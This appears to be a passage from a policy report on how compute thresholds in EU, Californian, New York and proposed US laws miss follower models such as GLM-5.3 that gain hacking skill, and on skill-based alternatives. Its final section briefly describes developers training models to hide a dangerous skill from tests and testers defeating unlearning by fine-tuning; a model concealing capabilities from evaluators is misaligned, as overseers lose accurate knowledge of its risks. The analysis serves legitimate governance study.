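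On balance, the argument for relaxing safeguards is convincing only for tasks that a freely available model already does as well.

### What a framework can't reach

A framework binds only the company that adopts it. Z.ai chose to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and Moonshot chose to remove security data from K3.1 Pro's training. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds did not require Z.ai or Moonshot to do more. Project Glasswing likewise controlled access to Anthropic's model but did not affect what Z.ai could train or publish.

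Companies can change their own frameworks. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that voluntary rules can still spread through a "Race to the Top". Some recruits choose an employer for its safety practices, and rivals copy those practices to compete for staff. This pressure is probably weaker on a developer in another country that hires from a different pool of people. Amodei also calls for legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development.

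## Laws that decide coverage by training compute

A law can bind developers who never adopted a safety framework, but lawmakers first have to decide which models it covers. The European Union, California and New York all start from training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the model. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. By a rough estimate, GLM-5.3 is below both, though not far below the European one.

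### Why lawmakers chose compute

Before a training run starts, developers know roughly how much computation it will take, because they have to reserve the chips. They can't measure how well a model hacks until they have trained it, so a compute threshold can alert a regulator months earlier than a test can. Test results can also depend on software settings, as GLM-5.3's did in Japan, while a count of training operations does not.

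Training compute is also fairly hard to game. A developer who uses less of it to stay under a threshold usually gets a weaker model, and auditors can check the developer's reported figure against cloud bills and chip purchases.

Lawmakers wanted a measure that identifies the strongest models overall. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the EU set its compute threshold to capture the most advanced models of the time. The law's preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls this an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted over time and supplemented with capability benchmarks. LawAI, a legal research institute, told California's advisers that compute is an "excellent initial filter" and that capability evaluations are a promising complement.

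CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces American compute thresholds to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, it set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. California and New York later adopted the 10^26 threshold but not the lower one for biological models.

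### The rules in force

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong in this group, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A developer can contest the presumption, according to *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

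The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The definition doesn't specify whether matching the most advanced models in a single skill is enough. The developer of a model that equalled them only at hacking could argue against designation, although the model's effect on public safety could still count as equivalent impact.

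California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), lawmakers narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust one of the definitions by regulation.

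New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The December version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered models distilled from them at a computing cost of more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's definition, which has no clause on distillation. The final version also uses a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

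The discarded clause could have mattered for trailing developers that train their models to imitate stronger ones. GLM-5's final training run probably cost about $10 million, assuming that each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour. A distilled model that cost that much to train would have exceeded the $5 million threshold. But the December version regulated only developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models, so it might not have covered GLM-5's developer, Z.ai, anyway.

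Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law of its own, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Companies that modify someone else's model

Further training can add a hazardous skill with little compute, so coverage also depends on how a law treats the company that does this training. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model generally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out how much compute the original training used, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

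California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total training compute. But the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier developer as someone who has themselves used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. A start-up that added a few weeks of training to another company's published weights would not qualify. The biology start-up in METR's example would probably fall outside the Californian law too, and the European law would cover it only if its retraining was very large.

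Europe treats distilled models more strictly. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines count the computation behind both the original model and the distillation, so that a compact version of a large model doesn't escape coverage. This works well for a developer's own mini models. Applying it to Z.ai would be much harder, because the Commission would have to show that Z.ai had distilled an American model and then decide whether GLM-5.3 counts as a version of it.

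### An estimate for GLM-5.3

Analysts estimate the compute of a training run with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the model. Only active parameters count because many large models, including Z.ai's GLM-5, use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

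The developer's paper, *GLM-5* (2026), gives 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and 28.5 trillion training tokens for the base model. The estimate is therefore:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Z.ai then trained the model on 20 billion more tokens to adapt it to a form of attention that needs less compute. This adds less than 0.1% to the total. The rule also omits the compute for attention itself, a larger amount that grows with the length of the text. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on passages of up to about 200,000 tokens, so the true total is higher than the rule's estimate.

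GLM-5.3 probably has the same base as GLM-5. The *GLM-5.3* model card confirms that it shares a base with GLM-5.2 and cites the GLM-5 paper as its technical report, but it doesn't identify the base as GLM-5's. Its page lists 753 billion parameters, close to the paper's 744 billion. Even if the design is the same, Z.ai could have trained the base on more text between GLM-5's release in February and GLM-5.2's in June.

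Post-training compute also counts toward the European threshold. The AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the total, and Z.ai has not published a compute figure for either. The estimate leaves another 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, or 46% of the base model's compute. Reinforcement learning takes about two operations per active parameter to generate a token and six more to learn from it. At that rate, Z.ai could have trained on about ten trillion tokens of attempts, or 100 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each, before crossing the threshold.

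That is a lot of training for a company short of chips, so GLM-5.3 is probably below 10^25. But several rounds of post-training, the attention compute left out of the estimate and some extra pretraining could together have pushed it over that threshold, and outsiders can't check. It is almost certainly below the American threshold of 10^26, because Z.ai would have had to add nearly 14 times the base model's compute to reach it.

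If GLM-5.3 was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's lighter rules still apply to it. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. Z.ai would need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, neither of which addresses hacking. The Commission would have to designate the model as posing systemic risk before it could require tests for that risk.

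Even if California's law had applied, it would not necessarily have kept GLM-5.3's weights private. The law mainly requires disclosure and doesn't make developers get approval before a release.

### A biology model and a small hacking model

The Arc Institute's genome model Evo 2 was trained with about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. But it generates DNA sequences instead of language, so it is probably not a general-purpose model in the EU's sense. If so, the Commission could not designate it either, because it can designate only general-purpose models. Evo 2's training compute was also about 20 times the biology threshold in the 2023 order, but the model came out in February 2025, a month after the order ended.

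Alias Robotics trained its small hacking model, alias3-micro, for 314 processor-hours. Even if each processor performed two quadrillion operations per second, that is only about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP. If the developer of the underlying four-billion-parameter model trained it on ten trillion tokens, that took 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule of thumb. The EU's guidelines would make Alias Robotics the provider of a new model if it had used a third of that, or 8 × 10^22 FLOP. It used at most about 3% of this threshold.

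| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | EU | California and New York | US order of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 6.8 × 10^24, plus post-training | General-purpose, probably below the systemic-risk line; open to designation | Below the line | Below the line |
| Evo 2 | 2 × 10^24 | Probably not general-purpose | Below the line | Above the biology line |
| alias3-micro | 2.4 × 10^23, mostly the assumed base | Modification too small to make its developer a provider | Below the line | Below the line |

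A law's failure to cover a model matters only if the model is dangerous. Neither alias3-micro nor Evo 2 has shown much hazardous ability in tests. GLM-5.3 is the serious omission because it can build working attacks on Firefox.

### Whether a filter is enough

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that much smaller models soon outperformed, including Meta's Llama 3 8B. By the rule of thumb, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much. Hooker also pointed out that fine-tuning, tools and longer reasoning can improve a model with little or no extra training compute.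 She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, defended a more limited use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that it is an imperfect proxy for risk, but considered it the best available way to select general-purpose models for a closer look. Under their proposal, a developer whose model crosses the threshold would notify regulators and have the model evaluated, and regulators would choose safeguards after seeing the results. If the model proved harmless, the developer would have to do only some paperwork and testing.

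This defence works well for models that a threshold covers unnecessarily, but less well for dangerous models that fall below it and never get the closer look. Those missed models are the concern when a skill spreads early, because methods improve and a follower may need less compute than the leader did. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell by two-thirds a year, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take about 10^25 two years later and could appear in models well below the American threshold.

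Evidence since 2024 has mostly strengthened Hooker's objection as it applies to hacking. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploit score without changing the base model. If the additional training had used a tenth as much compute as the base model, the total would have risen from 6.8 × 10^24 to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, too small a change to attract a regulator's attention. There is also some evidence against the objection, because developers who use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning raise the total that the laws count. A threshold could eventually cover such a developer, but the timing would depend on total training compute rather than on when the model learned to hack.

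Compute used when people run a model is harder still to regulate this way. A larger token budget alone more than tripled the length of the cyber tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex could handle. Processing 100 million tokens with a model of GLM-5's size takes about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the base model's training compute. Even if a law counted this compute, the total would barely change. An attacker can also pay for those tokens long after the developer's legal status has been settled.

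Heim and Koessler's position is still reasonable if a high compute figure is only one of the ways a model can come under a law. The EU partly allows for this through its power to designate models that fall below the figure. SB 53's definition, which New York copied, has no equivalent.

### The federal bills of late 2026

Three major frontier AI bills were before Congress in early December, and none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. These powers would make coverage matter more than it does under the state laws.

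The July text of Representative Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* defined a frontier model most explicitly, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The accompanying *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that later "substantial modification" counts towards the total, and that the regulator can raise the bill's thresholds by rule, which would narrow its coverage. GLM-5.3 would fall outside this definition, as it does California's. Trahan has since revised the bill.

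The July text closed a different gap. The online commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that an earlier draft bill had decided coverage by revenue alone, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without having any duties under it. Under the FRONTIER Act, transparency and incident reporting apply from the day a developer crosses the compute line, whatever its revenue. This covers well-funded newcomers, but not followers that need too little compute to cross the line.

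The sponsors of the other two bills describe their targets in words. In Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act applies to "frontier artificial intelligence", with no compute figure. Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Those two qualities do not always go together. GLM-5.3 was arguably among the most dangerous models anyone could download in August, but it was not among the most advanced in the world.

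The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, while MONITOR would require approval before a covered model's release. Either could uncover a single hazardous skill, but only in models the regulator has authority to examine. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. If open-weight models keep trailing the frontier by the lags measured in 2026, they could reproduce several rounds of frontier progress in that time.

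Compute thresholds also differ in who can change them. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal set the threshold at 10^26 and let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that Congress would have had to approve any change by joint resolution. The European Commission can amend its thresholds through secondary legislation, which is likely to be quicker.

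Lowering the threshold also has opponents. In October, the technology investor David Sacks said that a draft bill written by Anthropic would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models and eventually catch most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The estimated training compute for GLM-5's base is about a third below even that threshold. A threshold low enough to be sure of including it, such as 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would also cover many models with no unusual hazardous skill and increase the burden Sacks describes.

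The Trump administration has been running what amounts to a licensing system for new models under an unpublished framework. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the public doesn't know which models the framework covers.

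## Proposals for thresholds tied to a skill and its expected spread

Compute thresholds and rules about "the most advanced" models can miss a model behind the frontier that becomes good at one dangerous skill. Researchers and developers have proposed alternatives based on the dangerous skill and how soon other developers are likely to have it.

### How capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a theory of this spread. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it, which they call the access effect. The same improvements also let the biggest spenders train better models, which they call the performance effect. A new dangerous skill should therefore appear first at a leading developer and reach others later. Pilz and colleagues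 call the time in between a critical period for preparing.

Their figures give a rough estimate of that period. Chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of reaching that accuracy about every six and a half months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would then need about 22 months to catch up (6.5 × log₂ 10).

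The lags measured in 2026 are much shorter. Rates from image recognition may not apply to language models, but the difference suggests that followers do more than wait for costs to fall. They also copy methods and outputs, and focus on particular skills. When one of them publishes its model's weights, everyone else gets the skill without training a model.

The theory also has an exception for specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much training computation as the language model GPT-3. If a dangerous skill needs so little computation, a small developer could reach it first, and nobody would have a critical period.

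In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes rules about the frontier, which can follow the few largest training runs, from rules about a fixed danger, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, which have to cover more developers every year as the cost of developing that capability falls. Toner considers it unworkable to indefinitely prevent such a skill from spreading. She would use the time before it spreads widely, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to strengthen defences, and would lengthen it by modestly delaying the spread or by forecasting the danger earlier.

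Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Against attacks on critical infrastructure, for example, governments could deter attackers by improving detection and international prosecution, operators could use AI to block intrusions, and backup systems could limit the damage. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that limits on an absolute level of capability would eventually apply to very small developers, perhaps even individuals. A threshold for one skill has the same problem, so it is better suited to giving society time to adapt than to serving as a permanent barrier.

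### How long defenders have

The preparation window is too short if repairs take longer than the skill takes to spread:

shortfall = repair time − lag in the skill − head start

The head start is any time defenders gain by starting work before the frontier model appears. Suppose they have no head start and need nine months to fix the weaknesses a new skill exposes. With AISI's cyber lag of four to seven months, they would fall two to five months short. AISI's figure describes past lags, so the next one could differ. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a little under five months in exploit development, which is within AISI's range.

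Defenders could close the gap by starting two to five months earlier. OpenAI publicly warned about Astra only 27 days before its release, so the trigger would have to come well before such a warning. Defenders could also cut repair time from nine months to between four and seven, which requires no cooperation from followers. A third option is to lengthen the lag to nine months through chip controls, defences against distillation or delayed releases. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 would have closed between a tenth and a quarter of the gap.

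A planner who uses the overall lag instead of the skill's own lag will miscalculate the shortfall. Both cases in the table use an assumed repair time of nine months.

| Model | Overall lag (months) | Lag in the skill (months) | Shortfall using the overall lag | Shortfall using the skill's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, cyber skill overall | 6.1 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, network attacks | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 |

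The planner would prepare too slowly for GLM-5.2, but would overestimate the urgency for K3.1 Pro and might restrict models or rush patches unnecessarily.

In practice, neither repairs nor the spread of a skill takes a fixed time. The economic model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats both as random, with a constant chance of completion each month. If access has no scheduled end date, the probability that a defender finishes before attackers get an equivalent model is:

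probability = average lag / (average lag + average repair time)

This gives 31% for a four-month lag and 44% for a seven-month one. If the average lag rose to nine months, equal to the repair time, the probability would be only 50%, so half the defenders would still be late.

When the average lag is four months, starting five months early raises the probability from 31% to 60%, while adding five months to the average lag raises it to 50%. An early start helps more because no attacker can have the skill during those five months, whereas some attackers will get it quickly even when the average lag is long.

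### Testing every model for the skill

The most direct proposal is to test every model for the hazardous skill, whatever its size. *Small models, big threats* (2026) recommends adding capability tests to compute rules because compute is becoming a less reliable proxy for risk. An exploit test applied to every model would have covered GLM-5.3 and would also cover a small model trained only for hacking.

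It would also cover a huge number of harmless models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in *Beyond the Binary*. Japan's AI Safety Institute spent roughly $700 testing GLM-5.3. At that price, testing them all would cost $140 million, though most are smaller than GLM-5.3 and cheaper to run.

A short first test would reduce the burden. At $10 a model, it would cost $2 million. If it flagged 1% of the models, giving those 2,000 the full test would cost another $1.4 million. Nearly all of the flagged models would probably still be harmless, so a flag should lead to further testing and not directly to restrictions. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) applies the general principle that regulators should require the least burdensome of several equally effective tests. It also points out that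 researchers don't yet have good methods for determining which tests are equally effective.

Cheap tests are more likely to miss a dangerous model. Attackers can fine-tune open-weight models, so testers ideally should too, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that this is especially expensive at scale. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show a system is dangerous but can't show it is safe. A universal test is therefore useful for finding models that need attention, but a pass should not exempt a model from later checks.

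### Triggers based on a forecast

An ordinary capability test triggers a response only once a model has the skill. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that governments need to decide well before then who will act, and with what authority and resources. A trigger based on a forecast would start repairs or require tests before anyone had confirmed the skill.

One approach is to forecast during training which abilities a model will develop. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports predicting when abilities will appear from early signs in a network's internal circuits. The method raised no false alarms on 18 training runs in which the researchers had prevented the ability from appearing by removing data or changing the model's design. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%. Exploit development may also be harder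 to predict than an ability that appears abruptly, because it combines many skills and a developer can add much of it in post-training.

Regulators could instead forecast when other developers' models will match a skill that a frontier model already has. After Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April, a regulator who expected a lag of at least four months would have required exploit tests for new open-weight models from 7 August, one week before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. A regulator who used six months, the shortest lag AISI had measured in 2025, would have required the tests from October, after GLM-5.3's weights were public.

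Such a trigger should use the shortest plausible lag for each skill, because a few extra months of testing are better than missing a release that can't be undone. Even the four-month rule would have been too late for Kimi K3, which came out in July.

### Triggers set by the best open model

A regulator could also require safeguards only when a model is more capable than the best one people can already download. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company applied a similar standard to its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. Those versions were still no more capable at hacking or weapons-related tasks than existing open-weight models, so Thinking Machines published the weights.

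This standard places little burden on models that are harmless or give attackers nothing new. It would also have caught GLM-5.3, which was far better at exploits than Kimi K3. But the comparison has to cover each skill separately. A trigger based on exploits alone would have let K3.1 Pro through despite its skill at network attacks, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash already matched it at exploits.

Like any judgement based on marginal risk, the standard loosens with each release of a more dangerous model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares it to a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. That principle works if the existing systems are acceptably safe. The best open-weight model may already be too dangerous, so a regulator would also need a fixed limit.

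### Graded release of open weights

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green model with basic precautions, but should release a yellow model in stages or restrict access to it, and should suspend the release of a red one. The thresholds are stricter than those for closed models because developers must judge what a well-resourced attacker could do with the weights after further training.

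The zones also depend on how well society can absorb an attack, so a model could move from yellow to green once defenders have made their repairs. Most company thresholds are based only on what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* contrasts them with American aviation rules, which limit the probability of harm. Under those rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

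Thinking Machines proposes similar stages. A developer could first give defenders access through its own service, then open the service to the public with monitoring, and publish the weights last. It could also let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, which would give them many of the benefits of open weights while letting the developer revoke access. The company acknowledges it has not worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

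*Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends tying each stage to defensive milestones, such as tested patches and coverage of open-source software, because a fixed number of weeks can pass without any repairs.

Graded release reduces the harm from both kinds of error. People can use a wrongly flagged model through the developer's service while they wait for the weights, and the developer can withdraw a dangerous model if testers discover the problem in time. But defenders who need to run a model privately also have to wait for the weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards did best in 44% of them, and early access for defenders followed by public release did best in 31%. These shares changed a lot when the range of assumptions changed, so they don't show that one policy is generally best.

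### Retesting after post-training

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai also recommends retesting after any material change to a model's training data, post-training, design, tools or form of release. A regulator who relied on GLM-5.2's results would have missed GLM-5.3's much greater exploit skill.

Fully retesting every modified model would waste effort on many harmless ones, including versions trained only to answer customers politely. Exempting models by their stated purpose would be risky, because training can increase a hazardous skill without the developer intending it, as happened with K3.1 Pro. A short exploit test after each round of post-training, followed by a full test if the score jumps, would address both problems reasonably well.

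A threshold tied to a skill and its expected spread would still miss improvements that happen outside the model, such as better scaffolds. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving defenders no time to adapt. Testers could recheck the strongest open-weight models every few months, but they could only warn defenders, since nobody can recall the weights.

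### Who would test the models of unwilling developers

Once weights are public, a government can test a model without its developer's permission. AISI and CAISI already do this, and AISI says it will keep evaluating leading open-weight models. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each might have been the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released. Choosing models this way is a sensible use of limited staff, but it could miss a specialised model that nobody expected to be dangerous.

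Testers can sometimes report their findings before a developer releases a model's weights, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. Moonshot released those weights 11 days after it opened its hosted service. Requiring a longer gap would give testers time to run more than a few tests.

Neither institute can make a Chinese company delay a release. Zhang notes that governments recognise restrictions on open weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use them. OpenAI has proposed making a strengthened CAISI the US government's main evaluator of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises that plan for listing obligations without explaining what has to be in place first.

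Hosting platforms could require a test result before listing a powerful model, whichever country it came from. This would cover followers that want a large audience, but a developer could publish the weights elsewhere. Platforms also struggle to enforce the rules they already have, and people often upload modified copies without the original restrictions.

### More rules and training to the test

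Separate thresholds for finding flaws, writing exploits, attacking networks and several biological skills would create many rules. Each would need its own tests, which testers would have to replace as models saturated them. Developers could also look for ways around the definitions. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% on a test covered by one of its safety thresholds. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to coding models. A later xAI model scored 49%, just under the limit.

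Some critics oppose heavier regulation of open weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July letter, organised by Microsoft and signed by 235 companies, which argued that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points to the enormous cost of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, even with enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck. The nuclear comparison is a strong argument against trying to block a skill permanently, but a weaker one against a test that costs a few hundred dollars and leads to a delay only when the result is alarming.

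Regulators can limit the number of rules by setting separate thresholds only for skills that could cause severe harm and may spread on a different schedule from general ability. Exploit development meets both conditions, but most skills don't. A regulator could also put all the thresholds in one law and let technical staff update the list of tests.

When a high score brings restrictions, a developer may train its model to hide a skill instead of inflating its score. Private tests make this harder, as do new ones like the set of recent Chrome flaws that OpenAI used for Astra. If the weights are open, testers can also retrain the model to bring back a hidden skill. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Testers can't retrain a closed model unless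 its developer gives them access, so a follower that keeps its weights private could still hide a skill.
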